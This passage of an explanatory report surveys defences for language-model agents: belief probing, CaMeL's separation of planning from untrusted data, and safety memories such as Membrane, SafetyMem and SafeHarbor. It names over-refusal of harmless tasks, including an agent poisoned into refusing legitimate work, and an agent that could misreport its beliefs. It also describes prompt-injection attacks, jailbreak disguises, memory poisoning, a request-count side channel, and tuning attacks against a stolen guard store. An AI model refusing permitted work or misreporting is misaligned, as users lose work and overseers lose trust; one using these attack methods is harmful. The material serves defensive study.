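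Two experiments looked for beliefs inside the model as well as in its text. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading prompts, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from the models' internal states during reasoning. The answer they decoded more often tended to be the final answer, and amplifying the signal for a chosen answer produced that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

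In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a looser connection between belief and action in agents moving through simple grid worlds. Changes in an agent's beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. Editing its internal state during reasoning gave only limited control over the action. But when the researchers inserted reasoning text from a different decision and made the agent act immediately, it followed the inserted text.

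The difference may come from the tasks. Answering a question about France is almost the same as stating a belief, while choosing a move also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. So even an accurate list of beliefs is a weak basis for predicting what an agent with an unknown goal will do.

None of these results shows that a model would report its beliefs honestly if it had a reason not to. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting. A readable belief layer helps operators find ordinary mistakes, but to prevent harmful actions they still need to check the actions.

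### CaMeL: a plan that outside data cannot rewrite

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which checks actions without having to read the model's beliefs. CaMeL addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. An ordinary agent receives those instructions in the same text as the user's request and may follow them.

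*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts of the design it builds on. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second language model reads outside material but cannot call tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it, and checks those labels against a written policy before a tool runs.

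Suppose Maria, an office manager, asks an assistant to email the seating plan for a staff dinner to the caterer named in yesterday's meeting notes. The task would go like this:

1. The planning model, which has not seen the notes, writes a program that opens them, gets the caterer's address, opens the seating plan and emails it to that address.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and passes them to the reading model, which returns an address.
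3. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the notes. The seating plan has a label listing the people who may read it: Maria, the caterer and the florist.
4. The policy allows an attachment to go only to people on its list. The caterer is on the list, so the interpreter sends the email.

The table shows what would happen if someone had tampered with the notes.

| Text planted in the notes | Result |
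|---|---|
| An instruction to delete Maria's calendar | The program has no step that deletes anything, so the calendar is safe |
| A stranger's address in place of the caterer's | The policy blocks the email, because the stranger is not on the list |
| The florist's address in place of the caterer's | The policy allows the email, and the florist gets it instead of the caterer |

Separating planning from reading is enough alone to stop the first attack. The second attack alters only the data in the plan, which is why CaMeL adds labels. The third succeeds because the policy checks whether the recipient may read the file, not whether Maria meant to send it to them.

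Outside data can also influence which steps the program takes. If Maria had asked the assistant to book a taxi only when the notes mentioned a late finish, a false sentence in the notes could have caused a booking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL's programs for a standard set of office tasks had an average of 3.7 branching points, about half of which depended on a language model's answer. An attacker may therefore be able to choose between actions that the plan already allows, but cannot add new ones.

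This protection does not depend on how beliefs and actions are related inside the model. Even if they are one process, as active inference holds, the text in the notes reaches the tools only through software that treats it as data. The policy is also easier to apply than Scientist AI's guardrail, because it compares labels instead of estimating the chance of harm. But someone has to write sensible rules for every tool, and Tallam and Miller (2025), two researchers at a security firm, warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that these rules become hard to maintain in an organisation with hundreds of tools.

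### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with no attacks present. The agents with CaMeL completed substantially fewer tasks.

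*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a much lower figure for CaMeL on the original tasks.

| System | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| SecureClaw | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

None of the 629 attempted attacks on CaMeL succeeded. An agent that did nothing would also resist every attack, so this result means little without the number of completed tasks. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for this comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so the 30% completion rate may understate what CaMeL can do. The gap between 30% and 67% also suggests that the share of tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the setup.

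Part of the overhead comes from planning before seeing any data. A typical AgentDojo plan has about 52 lines of code and five tool calls. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the plans grew to about 213 lines and 41 tool calls, because the planning model had to allow for whatever might appear. Using a second model also takes time, and Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could delay a response by more than ten seconds.

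Information can also escape without breaking any rule. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the request log can count the requests and learn the number.

### A harmful user

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If Maria asked the assistant to find her colleagues' home addresses and send each a threat, the planning model could write a program to do it, and the interpreter would run the program if the labels allowed each step. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the first message for suspicious links and phrases, mainly because attackers can trick an honest user into pasting a harmful prompt. A user who describes a harmful task in ordinary words would probably pass this screening.

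CaMeL also does not limit what its models know, so refusal training and classifiers still have to deal with a user who wants only an answer. ABBEL and Agent-BRACE offer no more protection here, since both papers tested whether agents could win games, answer questions and write code, not whether they would refuse harmful tasks.

CaMeL's labels could still help protect a separate knowledge store. A laboratory could label its restricted virology protocols so that only vetted staff may read them. The policy would stop an agent from emailing a protocol to anyone else, even if a planted instruction changed the recipient's address. As with any added store, this protection would not cover virology that the model learned in training.

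## Safety memories: a store of rules and past attacks

CaMeL leaves harmful requests from the user to refusal training and classifiers, and developers usually have to retrain a classifier before it recognises a new kind of attack. A safety memory avoids this retraining by keeping written rules and records of past attacks in a knowledge store, which a language model consults before deciding whether to block a request. The dangerous knowledge stays in the main model's weights, so this is still a barrier at output.

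Earlier safety memories mostly stored attacks and reasons to refuse. This encourages over-refusal, because many harmless requests superficially resemble attacks. Three systems from 2026, Membrane, SafetyMem and SafeHarbor, also learn from harmless requests.

### One pair of requests in Membrane

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of up to 200 "cells". Each cell pairs the conditions for blocking a harmful request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one.

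In one of their examples, someone asks where traffickers sell illegal ivory, supposedly for research that will help to stop poaching. The harmless counterpart asks where visitors can legally photograph elephants. Membrane turned this pair into a cell in four steps:

1. The guard, a language model that classifies requests, accepted the ivory request as genuine research. The training data marked the request as harmful, so the system recorded a successful jailbreak.
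2. A planner searched the store, found no cell that covered the case and chose to create one. It could instead have updated a cell, deleted a misleading one or done nothing.
3. A writer filed the new cell under "persuasion", because the request relied on a respectable excuse. The blocking condition is a persuasive excuse for wanting practical details of illegal activity. The allowing condition is the question about elephants.
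4. Ordinary software checked the cell's format and saved it.

The planner and the writer are the same language model as the guard, with different instructions.

Suppose someone later sends the ivory request in different words. Software computes a vector for it and scores every cell:

score = w × (1 + cosine similarity) / 2,

where w is a weight that is normally 1. A cell with a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores 0.9. The language model then reviews the 15 best cells and discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads up to five of the rest. It should find that the request meets the ivory cell's blocking condition and refuse before the main model receives it. The question about elephants may bring up the same cell, but it meets the allowing condition, so the guard should let it through.

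This pair leaves a wide gap between its two conditions. A journalist who asks how the ivory trade is organised doesn't clearly meet either condition, so the guard has to decide without a clear match. Many of the pairs for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for chatbots, leave the same gap. A language model wrote the harmless counterparts, and three of the researchers rated how harmful 100 of them looked, giving an average of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5.

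### How much the store adds

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on HarmBench and on AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks for agents. They used Qwen3-8B as both the main model and the guard, and disguised the requests with six jailbreak methods. Before the tests, they filled the store from 80 HarmBench examples or 32 AgentHarm examples, then left it unchanged. The AgentHarm test measured only whether the model would describe how to carry out a task, without having an agent attempt it.

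The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Membrane let through and of harmless requests that it refused.

| Disguise | HarmBench: harmful let through | HarmBench: harmless refused | AgentHarm: harmful let through | AgentHarm: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement | 16.0 | 4.1 | 44.3 | 7.4 |
| Persuasion | 22.3 | 6.1 | 53.2 | 14.0 |
| Branching search for a better prompt | 8.2 | 4.9 | 26.3 | 8.9 |
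| Request nested in an ordinary task | 0.3 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Reversed letters or words | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 12.3 |
| Library of past tricks | 20.5 | 2.9 | 42.8 | 8.0 |

With no guard, 77% to 94% of the harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench and 96% to 100% on AgentHarm. Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless agent tasks, while competing guards refused 28% to 85%. But Membrane still let through about half of the harmful tasks under three of the disguises. The guards that blocked more of these tasks also refused more than half of the harmless ones.

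The low refusal rate may not carry over to other models. When Choi and colleagues repeated the AgentHarm tests with four other open models, Membrane refused 11% to 48% of harmless tasks.

A guard can also catch many attacks without any store. The next table separates the guard's contribution from the store's, using averages over the six disguises and the undisguised requests. The results come from a slightly later version of the system.

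| Contents of the store | HarmBench: harmful let through | HarmBench: harmless refused | AgentHarm: harmful let through | AgentHarm: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Past requests and the guard's decisions | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Cells with blocking conditions only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Full Membrane | 11.2 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 14.0 |

The store provides a large part of the protection on HarmBench, but on AgentHarm the guard alone provides most of it. The third row supports the idea behind the pairs, because cells that describe only attacks roughly doubled the refusals of harmless agent tasks.

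The store also made the guard refuse fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals fell from 16.0% without the store to 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of harmless requests that look suspicious, the guard refused 56.9% without the store and 33.5% with it. The guard blocked about as many of XSTest's harmful requests with the store as without it.

### SafetyMem: descriptions of attacks and rules for judging them

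*SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses two stores. The semantic store describes types of attack, such as role-play, and keeps past examples of each. The episodic store holds rules for examining a request, such as how to look for a harmful meaning behind a metaphor.

When a request arrives, software looks for similar examples in the semantic store. A language model then reads the matching description together with the rules and decides whether the request is harmful. The rules apply to every request, so the model still has some guidance if the search finds nothing.

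When the system misjudges a training example, a language model revises one of the rules or adds a new one, then tries the example again. After a success, the model writes a harder version of the attack, and if that version gets through, the model updates the rules again.

Well-known jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.04% of the time, so Wang and colleagues added a harder test with 483 stealthy harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The table gives percentages. Where there are two figures, the first is for the undefended model.

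| Model | Stealthy attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused with SafetyMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2 / 15.8 | 21.1 / 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 / 13.7 | 21.0 / 12.0 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8 / 10.1 | 19.9 / 10.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.4 / 18.2 | 20.5 / 21.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 / 11.8 | 18.1 / 11.6 | 3.1 |

SafetyMem refused fewer OR-Bench prompts than the six other defences in the comparison, but without figures for the undefended models, it is unclear whether it made them more or less cautious. Results on the harder test may also overstate SafetyMem's performance somewhat, because the test's prompts come from the same collection as the harmless examples used to refine the rules, although the researchers removed any overlap.

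With GPT-4o, removing the store of rules raised the success rate of stealthy attacks from 11.8% to 22.4%. Removing the store of attack descriptions raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11.6% to 27.6%, which suggests that specific descriptions of attacks help a model recognise when a prompt is not an attack.

### SafeHarbor: a tree of prohibitions and exemptions

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) arranges its rules for agents in a tree. The upper branches are broad categories of risk. Each leaf covers a narrow kind of attack and holds a prohibition and an exemption, much like a Membrane cell. To write a leaf, a language model compares a harmful example with the three most similar harmless ones. If a later attack adds little to an existing leaf, the model refines that leaf instead of creating another.

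SafeHarbor saves time by letting obviously harmless requests skip the full check. A small network measures a request's distance from two learned points, one typical of harmful requests (d_H) and one typical of harmless requests (d_B):

harm score = e^(−d_H) / (e^(−d_H) + e^(−d_B)).

A request at distances of 3 and 1 scores about 0.12. The system allows a request without further checks if its score is low enough and it closely resembles a known harmless request. For all other requests, the system retrieves the nearest leaves and uses a language model to decide whether the prohibition or the exemption applies.

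The table shows AgentHarm results for five models, first without SafeHarbor and then with it. The usefulness score, which is best at 100, measures how well the agent did on harmless tasks.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 / 93.2 | 50.0 / 25.0 | 44.2 / 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 / 89.2 | 0.0 / 9.1 | 52.8 / 49.4 |
| Mistral-8B | 0.0 / 86.9 | 0.0 / 21.0 | 69.1 / 53.0 |
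| GPT-5 | 69.3 / 84.9 | 2.8 / 5.6 | 69.4 / 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8 / 94.3 | 1.1 / 17.6 | 82.1 / 65.7 |

The paper's headline usefulness score, 63.6, comes from GPT-4o, which refused half of the harmless tasks to begin with. The other four models became less useful, GPT-5 only slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B, removing the exemptions raised refusals of harmless tasks from 9.1% to 25.0% and of harmful ones from 89.2% to 94.3%. This agrees with Membrane's result that storing the harmless side prevents over-refusal, but it also shows that the exemptions made the model miss more attacks.

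### Adding a rule instead of retraining

A developer can add a cell to Membrane between requests, whereas updating a guard by retraining it also requires testing and a new release. The cell affects only requests that retrieve it, and anyone can read or delete it. However, checking the memory slows the answer to every request. Membrane's checks took about 13 seconds on HarmBench with the researchers' hardware, or 2.3 seconds without the step that discards irrelevant cells. SafeHarbor averaged 0.3 seconds in a separate test.

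Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on attacks that neither had encountered. They left one HarmBench disguise out of the examples, used the rest either to fill the store or to fine-tune the guard, and tested both on the missing disguise. To summarise the results, they combined the share of harmful requests blocked, b, with the share of harmless requests allowed, a:

balanced score = 2ab / (a + b).

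The fine-tuned guard averaged 88.9 over the six disguises, and Membrane averaged 84.8. Membrane's average rose to 90.9 when it could also learn from the new attack as it arrived, which the fine-tuned guard had no chance to do.

By the end, Membrane let through more harmful requests than the fine-tuned guard, an average of 12.7% compared with 0.9%, but it refused fewer harmless ones. Membrane refused at most 5.4% of harmless requests, while the fine-tuned guard refused 17.5% to 20.4%. On OR-Bench-Hard, the fine-tuned guard refused 94.1%. Fine-tuning on a small set of attacks seems to have made it refuse too many harmless requests. Retraining doesn't always have this effect, since Anthropic's classifiers refuse far fewer ordinary queries, although ordinary traffic is also much easier to judge.

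Learning during use helped most against persuasion attacks on the AgentHarm benchmark. The share of harmful tasks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. A separate language model judged whether each decision was right, but the benchmark supplied the harmless counterparts, which the system would have to write itself in real use.

Another experiment tested whether examples of one attack help the guard against others. Choi and colleagues filled the store with examples of a single disguise, then tried the remaining ones. On HarmBench, the balanced score was 92.8 for the familiar disguise and 80.8 for unfamiliar ones, compared with 60.5 for an empty store, so the stored examples clearly helped. On AgentHarm, the scores were 79.0 and 69.5, compared with 71.5 for an empty store. The 71.5 figure includes undisguised requests, so the comparison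 is not exact, but it provides little evidence that examples of one attack on agents help against others.

Developers can also move a store from one model to another, which they can't do with an update to a guard's weights. Wang and colleagues found that stores built with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 made smaller models such as Llama 3 8B harder to jailbreak. They caution that a store's quality is limited by the attacks used to build it, and that many public collections of attacks are small or repetitive.

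### Poisoning the store

Any system that learns from its users can learn something false. An attacker might poison a safety memory so that the system permits harmful requests, or refuses harmless ones and becomes useless.

Choi and colleagues tested both on HarmBench. In one test, the attacker could influence what Membrane learned but could not write to the store directly. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the share of harmful requests that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who wrote cells directly to the store raised those refusals to 32.1%, but still at most 2.5% of harmful requests got through. The guard treats cells as advice, which limits the damage a false one can do.

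Lowering the weight w to 0.1 for unvetted cells kept the planted ones from reaching the guard, because under the scoring formula a planted cell can then score at most 0.1, while an ordinary cell with a cosine similarity of zero scores 0.5. A genuine lesson with the same low weight wouldn't reach the guard either until someone approved it, so an operator who applied this rule to all new cells would lose much of the speed that makes a store attractive.

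*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a different safety memory, SED, which writes its own rules after attacks on an agent. Noor and Jiang planted an instruction in material that the agent would read. When the agent obeyed, SED correctly identified an attack, but it often wrote a rule that treated that whole type of action as suspect, rather than instructions from outside material. The agent then completed 18 of 50 legitimate tasks of that type for ordinary users, down from all 50 before the poisoning. In a second set of runs, it completed 52%. SED still blocked the original attack, and the poisoning did not affect unrelated tasks.

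One successful attack was enough, but three newer models ignored the planted instructions, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang also found that SED could poison itself without an attacker by misclassifying legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful. Giving it a harmless counterpart, as Membrane does, reduced the resulting over-refusal but did not eliminate it. Testing each new rule on harmless requests before saving it worked about as well.

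*The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that an agent's memory search ranks entries by similarity without checking whether they deserve trust. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends recording where each entry came from, so that a system can demote or quarantine those from untrusted sources. This works well against someone who writes directly to the store. It is harder to apply to SED, which wrote the harmful rule itself and would have to trace it back to the material that prompted it.

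Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows both the store and the guard's instructions. Such an attacker could target the allowing conditions. In Membrane's agent cells, some of these conditions override signs of danger, so a false one could do more harm than a false reason to refuse.

### Missed rules and missing guards

A safety memory also fails when the search doesn't find the right rule. SafeHarbor's tree returned irrelevant material about a quarter of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary search. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list, refusals of harmful tasks fell from 89.2% to 48.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. If Membrane finds nothing useful, it depends on the guard alone, which let through about half of the HarmBench requests.

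Membrane's tests also used single-message attacks. Its categories include requests split across a conversation, but the results provide little evidence of how well it would detect them. A user who assembles a dangerous answer from the replies to harmless-looking questions might never send a message that matches a cell.

Someone who has the model's weights can run them without the guard or the store. They don't need malicious fine-tuning to remove the safety memory, because it was never in the weights. Without this protection, the model answered most of the disguised requests in these tests. A thief who also took the store would have a readable list of what the guard checks for, and could revise an attack until it matched none of the blocking conditions before using it on the provider's service.
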